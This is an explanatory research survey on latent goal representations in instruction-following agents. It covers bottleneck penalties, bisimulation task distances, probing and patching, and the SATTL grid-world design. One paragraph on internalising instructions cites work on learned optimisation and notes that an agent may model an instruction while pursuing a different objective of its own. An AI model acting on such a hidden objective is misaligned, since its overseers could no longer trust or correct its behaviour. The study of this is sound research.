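# Latent goal representations in agents that follow human instructions

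## What a latent goal is and what would count as evidence for one

A latent goal is a vector (a list of numbers) inside a neural network that represents what an agent is currently trying to do. The agent computes it from its instruction and usually also from what it perceives. The term comes from research on agents that follow instructions, such as simulated characters in grid worlds and robot arms. The instruction, or specification, may be an English sentence or a formula in logic. The network has to turn it into the agent's next movement, and researchers don't yet know whether the network forms anything like a representation of the goal in the process.

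*In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021) motivates the idea of a latent goal with two rooms. In the first, a robot stands at the centre of an empty room with a red square in the bottom right corner. The second room is identical except that the square is green. The robot is told "go to the red square" in the first room and "go to the green square" in the second. The instructions and scenes differ, but the robot can follow both instructions by turning towards the bottom right corner and moving straight ahead. An agent that represented its task in those terms would have one problem to learn instead of two.

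### The policy and its factored form

At each step the agent receives an observation, o, which may cover only part of the world. The agents of León and colleagues, for example, see only a limited distance around them. The policy is the function that takes the observation and the instruction, ℓ, and returns an action, a, or a probability for each possible action. It is usually written π(a | o, ℓ), the probability of action a given o and ℓ. Current robotics papers use nearly the same formula. In *CoachSI* (2026), which concerns robot policies that improve with help from a language coach, the only real difference is that the policy outputs a short sequence of actions at a time.

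Networks compute with numbers, so an encoder first turns the sentence into an embedding, a vector that represents the input. The embedding of "go to the red square" is the same wherever the square is, and it differs from the embedding of "go to the green square" even when the two squares are in the same place. It is therefore not yet the representation the agent needs in the two rooms.

Policies get their behaviour from training, mostly of two kinds. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect. If the agent is to follow instructions, the reward has to depend on them. *DexWAC* (2026), a paper on dexterous robot manipulation, writes the reward at step t as r(xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁, ℓ), where x is the state of the world, a is the action and ℓ is the instruction. The policy maximises the expected sum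 of γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Reaching the bottom right corner can therefore earn a reward under one instruction and nothing under another.

Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations, without rewards. The policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation and the instruction. Usually one sentence of instruction covers a whole demonstration, but *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition* (2026) attaches an instruction to every time step so that the language can match the current subtask.

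Both methods score the policy only by its actions, so neither penalises a policy that gets the right action without an internal goal. If each training scene is paired with only one instruction, the policy can learn the right action from the scene alone and ignore the instruction. Such a policy fails only when someone gives a different instruction. This is one reason researchers focus so much on out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, meaning performance on cases unlike those in training, such as a new instruction, an unfamiliar object or a larger map.

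The latent-goal proposal splits the policy into two stages:

z = f(o, ℓ), then π(a | o, z).

The first stage combines the instruction and the observation into the latent goal z. The second stage chooses the action from the observation and z, without the instruction. In the two rooms, f should return the same or nearly the same z, because the named square is in the same corner. What the second stage has learned about reaching that corner then carries over from red to green, provided that it does not respond to the colour, which is still present in o.

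This formula alone rules out nothing, because f could simply copy the instruction (z = ℓ), which gives back the ordinary policy. The split is meaningful only if something restricts what each stage receives or passes on. León and colleagues force z through a narrow layer and compute a separate description of the scene without access to the instruction. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) uses an encoder p(z | s, g) and a decoder p(a | s, z), where s is the state and g is a goal supplied from outside. During training, it subtracts from the reward a penalty, weighted by β, for the information about g that z carries once s is known. The narrow layer and the penalty are both forms of information bottleneck, a limit on how much information can pass from one part of a network to another.

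Factoring does not remove novelty either. If the agent has never met the word "green", f still has to find the green square, and the formula does not guarantee that it will. The second stage meets nothing new as long as f succeeds, so any gain in generalisation depends on f generalising.

Some work uses "latent goal" to mean a goal that depends only on the instruction. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as g = f(I), where I is the instruction. Under this definition, the two rooms can have different latent goals, and whatever makes the two tasks alike has to happen after g is computed.

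### Goals that designers build in and goals that researchers find

In the work of León and colleagues, designers set aside a channel for z before training starts. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) takes the same approach. Its network uses the instruction to predict a sequence of subgoals as points in its internal space, and a planner then looks for actions that lead close to them.

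Other researchers look for a goal inside an ordinary trained network that has no such channel. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. At one point in the network there are 128 channels, each a small grid of activations, and the researchers found eleven that tracked the position of the cheese. The agent received only the maze and no instruction, so the goal location it represented came from the observation alone.

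When designers build a goal channel into an agent, its location is known, but "goal" is at first only their label for its contents, and training may fill the channel with something else. When researchers instead find a representation in a trained network, they have to test both where it is and what it encodes. Finding it also doesn't show that it helps the agent, because nobody has trained the same network in a way that prevents the representation from forming.

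### Three claims and the studies that can test them

It is easy to slide between three claims about latent goals that need different evidence:

1. Presence: the network's activations carry information about the current goal.
2. Dependence: the agent's behaviour depends on that information.
3. Benefit: forming the goal in this particular way makes the agent generalise better than a comparable agent that does not.

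The distinction between information being present and behaviour depending on it is familiar outside machine learning. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. It points out that an internal state can hold highly goal-relevant information in an easily readable format and still play no causal part in behaviour. According to the review, people disagree about whether to call such a state a "representation". The name matters little here, as long as nobody infers from the presence of information that the system uses it. The benefit claim is different because it compares two designs rather than describing how one works.

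Testing whether a latent goal helps an agent requires a training experiment in which the two agents differ as little as possible. For this kind of control in *InfoBot*, Goyal and colleagues trained, alongside a standard agent, one with the same encoder and decoder as the full agent but with β set to zero, which removes the penalty without changing the architecture. If the full agent beats the β = 0 agent on larger maps, the architecture cannot be the explanation. Even a clean result would be weak evidence about what z contains, because a narrow channel might help just by making the training tasks harder to memorise.

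An instruction swap tests whether an agent's behaviour depends on its instruction. Researchers keep the scene fixed, replace the instruction with another that the agent could also carry out, and check whether the behaviour changes to match. The same kind of policy can pass or fail this test. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports swaps on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation. The policy completed the newly instructed task in 97% of episodes when ten tasks shared one scene, but in only 0 to 1% when each task had its own arrangement of objects. In the second case, it still performed the task paired with that arrangement.

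A successful swap shows that information travels from the sentence to the action, and so must exist somewhere in between, but not that it ever takes the form of a single goal vector. Researchers have to examine the agent's internal activations to establish that.

### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, to test whether a trained network encodes which corner the agent should head for, researchers run the agent through many rooms, record the activations h of one layer, label each record with the correct corner, and fit a classifier, typically a linear one of the form softmax(Wh + b). If the classifier predicts the correct corner in rooms it was not fitted on, the layer carries that information.

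Even if a probe can read a property from a network's activations, it does not follow that the network uses that property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer reading it. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property. A sufficiently flexible probe may even compute the property itself. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) present a small network in which a probe finds information that has no causal role. Such a case would arise if a unit held the exact sum of two inputs but its outgoing connection had weight zero. A probe could read the sum perfectly, but the sum would not affect the output.

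A probe may detect something that only correlates with the property being studied. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a language model's input was true. They did badly on negated sentences, even after training on all the positive counterparts and on other negated examples, so they had probably picked up a feature that accompanied truth in the training sets. A probe for "bottom right corner" could fail in the same way if red squares were usually there. As a partial safeguard, researchers can use a control task, training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

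A robot policy can contain information about a requested goal without acting on it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, asked two vision-language-action policies for a different object in an unchanged scene. Such policies build on a pretrained vision-language model and output motor actions. Linear probes recovered the newly requested object almost perfectly, yet in simulation the robots went for the original object in 86.5% and 96.5% of trials. The probes read activations at the positions of the instruction's own words, where the object's name would be expected to be present. Their accuracy does rule out the possibility that the robots failed because the network had lost the name altogether.

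Activation patching tests whether a network uses a representation by changing its activations. Researchers run the network on one input and save some of its activations, then run it on a second input, replace the corresponding activations with the saved ones, and see how the output changes. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network stores the sum of the first two at one location and uses it to compute the output. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If researchers replace the contents of that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6), the output should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it stays at 6, the hypothesis is wrong, even if a probe can read the sum there accurately.

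The same logic can separate a true latent goal from a stored copy of the instruction. We could take the activations from a run in which the agent is heading for a red square in the bottom right corner and insert them into a second run. In that run, the red square is at the top left, a green square is at the top right, and the instruction is to go to the green one. The agent's behavior can then distinguish three cases in which a probe could succeed. If the patched vector holds "red", the agent should turn to the top left. If it holds "bottom right", the agent should head for the bottom right corner, which is empty. If nothing downstream uses the vector, the agent should continue to the green square.

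Real results are rarely that clear, and they need controls. When Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the eleven cheese-tracking channels with activations from mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at a decisive junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacements came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. The difference is evidence that the channels affect behaviour by encoding the cheese's position, while the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

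Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against reading too much into a patching result, whether positive or negative. Inserting activations from a working run into a disrupted one tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting activations from the disrupted run into the working one tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for it. The two tests can give different results. If two components do the same job, disabling one may change little because the other takes over. A patching result also holds only for the kinds of input that the researchers compared.

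A model's goal can be much easier to decode than to change. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate grid worlds and decoded the rough location of its goal from a single layer. But in preliminary patching experiments, the model's actions changed only when they patched all layers at once. It is therefore unclear whether the model acted on the information they decoded.

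### Internalising an instruction

In the sense that matters for latent goals, an agent internalises a specification when it computes the specification into its internal state, so that the state at a given step reflects what the sentence or formula specifies. In a stronger sense, the agent adopts the specification as its own objective, but whether it does so is a separate question. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the word only for a version of the stronger sense, in which training changes the objective that a system pursues until it reliably matches the intended one. If the information instead arrives through the system's input and becomes part of what it represents about the world, the paper calls this modelling, and the system's own objective may still be different. Instructions arrive through the input, so even if an agent holds an accurate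 latent goal and acts on it in every situation that researchers have tried, this does not show what it would do when the instruction conflicts with something else it learned to pursue.

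## Theory: why a goal should depend on the current observation

An agent with a latent goal of the form z = f(o, ℓ) recomputes that goal at every step from the current observation o and the instruction ℓ, instead of encoding the instruction once at the start and reusing the same vector. Two formal arguments favour recomputing it. One concerns how much an agent needs to know about its goal at a given moment, and the other concerns which tasks it can treat as the same. Both come from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the goal g is usually a place to reach or a picture of the desired outcome, and s is the state of the world. For an agent that follows instructions, ℓ replaces g and o replaces s.

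### How much an action depends on the goal

Goyal and colleagues start from the conditional mutual information between the action and the goal, given the state:

I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G).

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, here in bits. The difference is how much, on average, learning the goal reduces our uncertainty about the agent's action when we already know the state. If the agent would do the same thing under every goal, the information is zero. If it has two equally likely actions and the goal determines which one it takes, the information is one bit.

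We can also write this quantity as a distance from a default policy, which averages the agent's behaviour over all goals:

π₀(a | s) = Σ_g p(g) π(a | s, g).

The default policy is our best prediction of the agent's action if nobody tells us its goal. In these terms,

I(A; G | S) = E[ KL( π(A | S, G) ‖ π₀(A | S) ) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

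In a T-maze, for example, the agent starts at the bottom of the T, and its goal is at the left or right end of the top bar, with probability ½ each. In the corridor, the best action is to go forward under either goal, so the policy and the default policy are identical and the divergence between them is zero. At the junction, the default policy turns left half the time and right half the time, while the policy that knows the goal puts probability 1 on one turn. The divergence there is 1 × log₂(1/½) = 1 bit, so the agent needs one bit of goal information at the junction and none in the corridor. Goyal and colleagues call places like the junction, where the goal changes the action, decision states.

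(The two expressions for the information agree only where the state gives no clue to the goal. In the left arm of the maze, the agent's position already reveals where it is going, so the true information is zero, but the default policy still mixes in an agent that would turn back. The divergence is then larger than the information, so penalising it still limits the information.)

Now suppose that the encoder receives only the goal as input. Its code must carry one bit to be useful at the junction, and because the input is the same in the corridor as at the junction, the code carries that bit at every step. Over ten corridor steps and the junction, a penalty on goal information counts eleven bits. If the encoder also receives the state, it can leave z uninformative until the junction, and the penalty counts only one bit. This is the simplest form of the argument for letting the goal representation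 depend on the observation.

The argument matters only if we have a reason to limit goal information. Goyal and colleagues expect that an agent that departs from its default behaviour only when it has to will learn habits that serve many goals and carry over to new places.

### Turning the information into a training penalty

Goyal and colleagues want to maximise

J = E[r] − β I(A; G | S),

where r is reward and β sets how heavily goal information counts against the agent. They cannot usually compute this directly, because the default policy requires an average over every possible goal. They replace it with a lower bound, in three steps.

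They begin by splitting the policy into an encoder and a decoder, so that π(a | s, g) = Σ_z p_enc(z | s, g) p_dec(a | s, z). The decoder never receives g, so everything it learns about the goal comes through z. By the data processing inequality, a general result that processing cannot create information, I(A; G | S) ≤ I(Z; G | S). The encoder that sees only the goal shows how the two can differ: in the corridor its z holds one bit about the goal, while the action holds none. Because z holds at least as much goal information as the action, penalising z gives a lower bound:

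J ≥ E[r] − β I(Z; G | S).

Next they write the information in z as a divergence, as before:

I(Z; G | S) = E[ KL( p_enc(Z | S, G) ‖ p(Z | S) ) ].

Here p(Z | S) is the average code at a state, taken over goals, so the troublesome average is still there.

Finally they put a distribution q(Z | S) of their own choosing in its place. For any q,

E[ KL( p_enc(Z | S, G) ‖ q(Z | S) ) ] = I(Z; G | S) + E[ KL( p(Z | S) ‖ q(Z | S) ) ].

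The last term cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is at least as large as the information. This gives the objective they train on:

J ≥ E[ r − β KL( p_enc(Z | S, G) ‖ q(Z | S) ) ].

In their experiments, q is a unit Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, at every state. This choice is convenient but makes the bound somewhat loose. Suppose that at the junction the encoder draws z from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.44, centred on 0.9 for the right-hand goal and −0.9 for the left-hand one. A decoder that looks only at the sign of z will turn the correct way about 98% of the time. The penalty is roughly 1.2 bits, although the choice needs at most one. In the corridor, the encoder can output the unit Gaussian under both goals, so the penalty is zero. The bound therefore overstates the amount of information but is still higher at the junction than in the corridor.

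### What the penalty did in mazes

Goyal and colleagues trained agents in mazes of two rooms and tested them in mazes of ten to twelve. The agents saw only a 3 × 3 patch of squares and got a reward only when they reached a green square in the furthest room. The agent with the penalty solved nearly every maze of ten small rooms, while a standard goal-conditioned agent solved fewer than half.

They ran the β = 0 control on a different task. Nine rooms form a square grid. The agent starts in the middle room and has to reach an object in one of the outer rooms. All three agents trained in rooms of 3 × 3 squares.

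| Agent | Success, 5 × 5 rooms | Success, 8 × 8 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard goal-conditioned agent | 56% | 36% |
| Encoder and decoder, β = 0 | 44% | 24% |
| Encoder and decoder with penalty | 81% | 61% |

The architecture without the penalty did worse than the standard agent, and adding the penalty gained 37 points at both sizes, which is good evidence that the penalty is responsible for the gain. The size of the gain is less certain because the figures have no error bars and, for each environment, come from whichever of five values of β gave the most improvement.

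The successful agents' behaviour suggests how the penalty helped. In the chains of rooms they learned to follow walls, and in the grid of rooms they headed straight from doorway to doorway. These habits work whatever the goal is, so the experiments support the idea that relying less on the goal helps an agent generalise. They provide little evidence about the quality of the goal code. They also don't isolate the effect of seeing the state, since the encoder saw it with and without the penalty. In addition, the "goal" that the agents received in the mazes was their distance from the target, which already changes as they move.

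A further test had agents follow language instructions, such as "Go to the northernmost tree", in a grid world of grass and water, using maps and instructions held out from training. With the penalty, the agent's normalised reward was 0.89 on instructions that referred to nearby objects and 0.81 on those that required comparing objects across the map. A baseline that combined separate embeddings of the map and the text scored 0.57 and 0.59. The test did not include an agent with β = 0, so the architecture may account for some of the difference.

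### When low goal information is a bad sign

A policy can ignore its instruction if each training scene is paired with only one instruction. I(A; G | S) is then zero however well the agent behaves, and a penalty on goal information does not train the policy to use the instruction.

*LangForce* (2026), which concerns vision-language-action policies, puts this as an inequality. With v for the image and a for the action,

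I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

If the image almost determines the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, and so is the information that the instruction can add about the action. *APT* (2026) shows that if H(ℓ | v) is at most ε, the best policy that ignores language has a training loss at most ε above that of the best policy that uses it. A network can still learn to use the instruction, but doing so barely reduces the training loss.

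*LangForce* therefore tries to increase the mutual information between instruction and action, whereas Goyal and colleagues reduce it. The two approaches are compatible because their training data differ. When goals vary within the same scene, an agent that ignores them loses reward, and this loss counteracts the penalty on using the goal. Nothing counteracts that penalty when each scene comes with only one instruction.

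Policies can also become less responsive to the goal for other reasons. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) measures how much a policy's action changes when the goal changes slightly. As the training horizon grows, policies respond less to the goal and more to the current state, even at the same distance from the goal. In policies trained purely by imitation, the response to the goal collapses. A low I(A; G | S) can therefore result from either a useful habit or a failure to use the goal.

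### When two tasks count as the same

The information penalty limits the information z holds about the goal at each state, but it does not require z to be the same in different states. An encoder could satisfy the penalty with one code for "bottom right" in the red room and an unrelated code in the green room. To say when the codes should match, we need to define when two tasks are the same.

Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, adapt one from an older idea. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues apply this to pairs of a state and a goal. The pairs (sᵢ, gᵢ) and (sⱼ, gⱼ) are equivalent if, for every action a and every class C of equivalent pairs,

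R(sᵢ, a, gᵢ) = R(sⱼ, a, gⱼ) and P(C | sᵢ, gᵢ, a) = P(C | sⱼ, gⱼ, a).

R is the reward and P the probability that the next pair falls in C. The goal stays fixed while the state changes.

The two rooms count as the same task only if the robot starts in the same place facing the same way, each action moves it the same way, and reaching the named square earns the same reward. The colours can differ, because they affect neither movement nor reward. An obstacle in the top left corner of only one room would make the tasks different, even if no sensible route went there, because the definition covers every action.

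Exact equivalence is too strict for most purposes, so Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also define a distance between tasks, which considers only the actions that the policy π would take:

d(sᵢ, gᵢ; sⱼ, gⱼ) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + γ W(Pᵢ, Pⱼ).

Rᵢ is the reward for the policy's next action in task i, Pᵢ is the distribution over what comes next, and γ is the discount factor. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. W uses d to measure that distance, so the definition of d is recursive. An obstacle that the policy never approaches does not affect d.

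The distance limits how differently the policy can perform on two tasks:

|V(sᵢ, gᵢ) − V(sⱼ, gⱼ)| ≤ d(sᵢ, gᵢ; sⱼ, gⱼ),

where V is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect. To see why, split each value into the next reward and everything after it. The difference between the next rewards is the first term of d. If later values differ by no more than the distance between the later pairs, then their averages differ by no more than W, which gives the second term. Starting from zero for all values and distances and applying this step repeatedly proves the bound. (The paper also gives a version of d that weights the reward term by 1 − c and the other by c. With c = γ, that version is smaller by a factor of 1 − γ, and the bound needs a matching correction.)

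The agent learns two encoders from this. For the task encoder, φ(s, g), training pushes the distance between two task codes towards d. For the state encoder, ψ(s), training pushes ψ(g) − ψ(s) towards φ(s, g), up to a constant. The policy π(ψ(s), φ(s, g)) has the two-stage form of a latent-goal agent, with φ(s, g) as z.

### Similar value, different action

The value bound does not ensure that tasks requiring different actions get different representations. For example, a room might have a red square in the bottom right corner and a green square in the bottom left, with the robot midway between them. Reaching either square takes the same number of steps. If the only reward comes on arrival and movement is deterministic, a policy that takes the shortest route to the instructed square collects the same rewards at the same times in both tasks, so d = 0. An encoder that matched d exactly would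 give both tasks the same φ. Since the robot is in the same state, ψ(s) is the same too, and the policy would receive identical inputs for two instructions that require it to turn in opposite directions.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the number of steps the policy needs is a determining factor in how close two tasks are. In the deterministic case above, it is the only factor. The stricter definition, which compares the effect of every action, does distinguish the two squares.

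Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, study this gap in general. They call a code Z action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0,

where A is the optimal action. Once we know the state and the code, the goal itself then tells us nothing more about what to do. They show that the average divergence between the optimal policy and a policy that sees only S and Z is the sum of two parts. One is modelling error, which better training can reduce. The other is I(A; G | S, Z), which no training of the policy can remove.

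In their example, an agent at position s on the integer line can step left or right to reach a goal g. The code |s − g| is enough to calculate the value of any state exactly, but it is the same for the goals s + 1 and s − 1, so the agent can't tell which way to step. The code s − g keeps the direction and lets the agent solve the task. The same problem appeared on simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes. Even with perfect intermediate goals, policies that used a code trained to predict value succeeded much less often than policies whose code was trained together with the policy.

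### Tests with analogies

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tested whether a task code from one scene works in another. A simulated robot arm had to move a drawer to a target position or press a button that opened or closed a second drawer. The drawers varied in position, colour and orientation, and up to four irrelevant objects lay around them. The agent learned from 50,000 steps recorded from a noisy expert.

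In the analogy test, the robot received a start picture sₐ and an end picture gₐ of the corresponding task in a different-looking scene, instead of a picture of its own goal, and acted on π(ψ(s), φ(sₐ, gₐ)). It succeeded in 40.3% of attempts, against 28.0% for the next best method, a variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing images. With unrelated video playing in the background, it succeeded in 30.3% of attempts, against 14.5% for the next best method, which learns by predicting later observations. The standard errors over five training runs were between 2.4 and 4.1 percentage points, so the lead is unlikely to be noise.

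The advantage was less consistent when the robot did receive a picture of its goal. On the drawer task it scored 0.533, against 0.483 for an agent that worked from raw pixels, a difference within the margin of error. With the button added and no background video, the variational autoencoder scored higher, 0.522 to 0.440. An agent that used the paired code φ without the separate state code ψ scored only 0.269 on the drawer task, so making a representation depend on both state and goal was evidently not enough by itself.

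### Goal codes that do not depend on the state

A code can leave out the current state and still contain everything the agent needs. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by how far it is from every state:

φ(g) = [d\*(s₁, g), d\*(s₂, g), …, d\*(s_K, g)].

Here d\* is a temporal distance, unrelated to the distance between tasks above. In a deterministic world it is the number of steps on the shortest path. More generally, d\*(s, g) = log_γ V\*(s, g), where V\* is the value under the best possible policy.

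Park and colleagues prove that some policy can act optimally from s and φ(g) alone. For each state s′ that an action might lead to, the policy looks up the distance to g in φ(g), then chooses the action with the highest expected γ^d\*(s′, g). This action is optimal because γ^d\*(s′, g) equals V\*(s′, g) by definition. They also prove that two observations of the same underlying state have the same code when they differ only in irrelevant noise. For example, two photographs of one arrangement of objects under different lighting have the same code because they are equally far from everywhere else.

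A goal representation doesn't have to depend on the current observation, because the policy can combine the two later. The remaining argument for making it depend on the observation is that it can then carry less information. Take an open 10 × 10 grid in which the agent can move in four directions or stop. A code that depends only on the goal has to distinguish all 100 cells, because an agent standing on any one of them should stop if that cell is its goal and move if it is not. With equally likely goals, that takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A code that can change with the state only needs to pick out one of five actions, which takes at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

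Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *DAGR* that a goal code that does not depend on the state must preserve every relevant distinction between goals with one mapping for all states, while a code that does can use a different mapping in each. If the code is too small for one mapping to preserve them all, the state-independent code loses information. They also argue that ignoring the state makes some policies harder to learn, but their proof compares only upper bounds on difficulty, and they state that it does not show that state-independent codes must be worse.

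The experimental results are mixed. On 13 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals in simulated mazes and with robot arms, Park and colleagues' goal code averaged 41% success with one learning algorithm, against 34% for unprocessed goals and 35% for an information bottleneck applied to the goal alone. With another algorithm, the bottleneck averaged 3%, against 33% for unprocessed goals. On two image-based puzzles, every learned goal code scored zero, while agents given the unprocessed goal image scored 22% and 65%. These agents combined the current image with the goal image at the start of the network, and they also scored zero when made to process the two images separately. Park and colleagues suggest computing the goal code from the current state as well as the goal.

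Lei and colleagues modified Park and colleagues' goal representation to depend on the current observation. Their agent succeeded more often than the original on all but one of the maze tasks that used state information, but it matched the original or did worse on manipulation tasks and puzzles. Most of the gain came from the gated connection through which the network adjusts the original representation. The component that explicitly marks differences between state and goal contributed little.

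In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of the goal code matters. In a large maze, agents succeeded 32.2% of the time with a learned distance code, 30.0% with exact distances and 31.9% with random numbers that only identified the goal's cell. Success rose by about 40 points when the same kind of random code was attached to the agent's own position instead. When the network used the current state to select what to read from the exact distances, success rose from 30.0% to 63.2%. The same change raised success with the learned code by only 3.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

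These results fit Park and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that the information is in the code but not that a network will learn to extract it. They also complicate the case for observation-dependent goals, because some of the benefit of combining state and goal may come from giving the network a clearer representation of the current state. Sakib and colleagues found that the gains from these two changes largely overlapped. Their method for combining state and goal did not help on the manipulation tasks they tried.

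### What the proofs leave open

Neither the information penalty nor bisimulation makes a goal code readable by people. We could scramble z with any reversible transformation, and it would hold as much information about the goal, provided the decoder undid the scrambling. Even a code we can read may be ambiguous. The single bit at the junction of the T-maze could mean "the goal is on the left" or "turn left now", and the agent would behave identically. In the extreme case, z is just the next action, which is action-sufficient but which few people would call a goal.

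The proofs also take the goal and its reward as given, so they cannot show that the code matches what the human meant. Suppose the designers want the robot to reach the red square but reward it for reaching the bottom right corner. If the square is always in that corner, the two tasks are equivalent under the definition, and an encoder need not distinguish them. The value bound holds for the reward as written.

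Changes in dynamics are another problem. The mazes in Goyal and colleagues' transfer tests were larger than the training mazes, but the agent moved in the same way. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues' bound also compares only tasks that share the same dynamics. If the floor of the green room becomes slippery, the same actions have different effects, and a task code learned on dry floors may no longer reflect which tasks are alike. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends this kind of distance to states in worlds with different dynamics. But calculating the distance requires some knowledge of the new dynamics, which a robot does not have when it first steps onto the slippery floor.

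## Grid-world experiments: a separate channel for the goal

In 2022, León and colleagues presented the latent-goal design at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with an experiment in two simple grid worlds. They trained agents by reinforcement learning to follow instructions, then tested them with new instructions and on larger maps. They built each network in two versions, one with a separate channel for the goal and one without, so the experiment mainly tests whether forming a goal this way helps an agent generalise.

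### Instructions in temporal logic

Every instruction in the experiment is a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. "Avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword" becomes

−grass U (+axe ∨ +sword).

A minus sign marks what must be false, a plus sign marks what must be true, and ∨ means "or". U means "until", with the safety condition on its left and the goal on its right. A sequence of states satisfies the formula if the agent reaches an axe or a sword at some step and is not on grass at any earlier step. If there is nothing to avoid, the left side is "true", so true U +axe means "reach an axe".

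León and colleagues call a formula of this shape an atomic task. Their language, safety-aware task temporal logic (SATTL), builds longer instructions from atomic tasks using two more operators, a semicolon for "and then" and ∪ for a choice between alternatives. SATTL extends the language used in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2020), where instructions only named things to reach. The plus sign is logically redundant, but it makes positive and negative instructions equally long, which helps networks learn negation when the instruction is given as a row of pictures.

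A formal language is convenient because a program can generate both the instructions and their rewards. The experiment used at least 200,000 training tasks in each world and 65,000 new ones for testing, which would be impractical to write by hand.

### The symbolic module

An ordinary program, the symbolic module, breaks a long formula into atomic tasks and gives the neural network only one task at a time.

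Suppose the instruction is to collect wood and then get either an axe or a sword. The module first lists every sequence of atomic tasks that satisfies it: wood then axe, and wood then sword. Both begin with wood, so the network receives "reach wood". An event detector, which the designers supply, reports which of the named things are present at the agent's position. When it detects wood, the module removes that task from both sequences and gives the network the combined task "reach an axe or a sword". If the agent finds a sword, the module discards the sequence that ended in an axe, and the instruction is complete.

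The module also issues the rewards. The agent gets +1 when it reaches the goal, −1 for a step that violates the safety condition without reaching the goal, and −0.05 for any other step. A violation does not end the episode, so an agent that has crossed grass can still collect the reward for reaching the axe.

These numbers determine how long a detour the agent should take to avoid grass. If the axe is six steps away and one of those steps crosses grass, the direct route earns 4 × (−0.05) − 1 + 1 = −0.2, ignoring the discount on later rewards. A detour that adds four steps earns 9 × (−0.05) + 1 = 0.55. A step on grass reduces the total reward by 0.95 more than an ordinary step does, so the agent should walk up to 19 extra steps to avoid one.

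The 2020 paper had already covered how such a module handles long formulas, so León and colleagues tested only atomic tasks. The "current goal" in their results is always that of a single atomic task.

### The two streams

In the standard design, an encoder turns the agent's view into numbers, and a central module combines them with the instruction. The result goes to a recurrent layer, which keeps information from earlier steps because the agent sees only part of the map. The final layers output a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward, which the training algorithm uses to determine whether an action was better than expected.

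The latent-goal design has two central modules. One receives the observation and the instruction, and its output passes through a narrow layer of 16 units. That layer's output is the latent goal, which León and colleagues write as L_g. The other module receives only the observation and produces a state vector, L_s. The recurrent layer receives both vectors, so the instruction can reach it only through L_g.

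Keeping the instruction out of the state vector is meant to make that vector general. An axe might be the goal in one episode and something to avoid in the next. The module that computes L_s does not receive the instruction, so it cannot learn to mark axes as good or bad and has to describe the scene in a way that is useful under any instruction.

Keeping L_g narrow then makes the rest of the network more likely to use this description. If L_g were wide, it could carry everything the agent needs, including the layout of the map, and the recurrent layer could work without L_s. The network would then behave much like the standard one. Because L_g has only 16 units, it should be easier for the network to get most of its information about the map from L_s and use L_g to specify the goal.

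### Two grid worlds and two kinds of novelty

One of the worlds is a flat, grey imitation of the game Minecraft, in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. Its objects have names like "axe" and "grass", but each is a patch of 9 × 9 pixels with randomly generated values. The instruction appears as a strip of pictures above the agent's view, showing the relevant objects and symbols for the logical operators. The test instructions used 20 objects that had not appeared in the agents' training or when the encoder was learning to tell objects apart.

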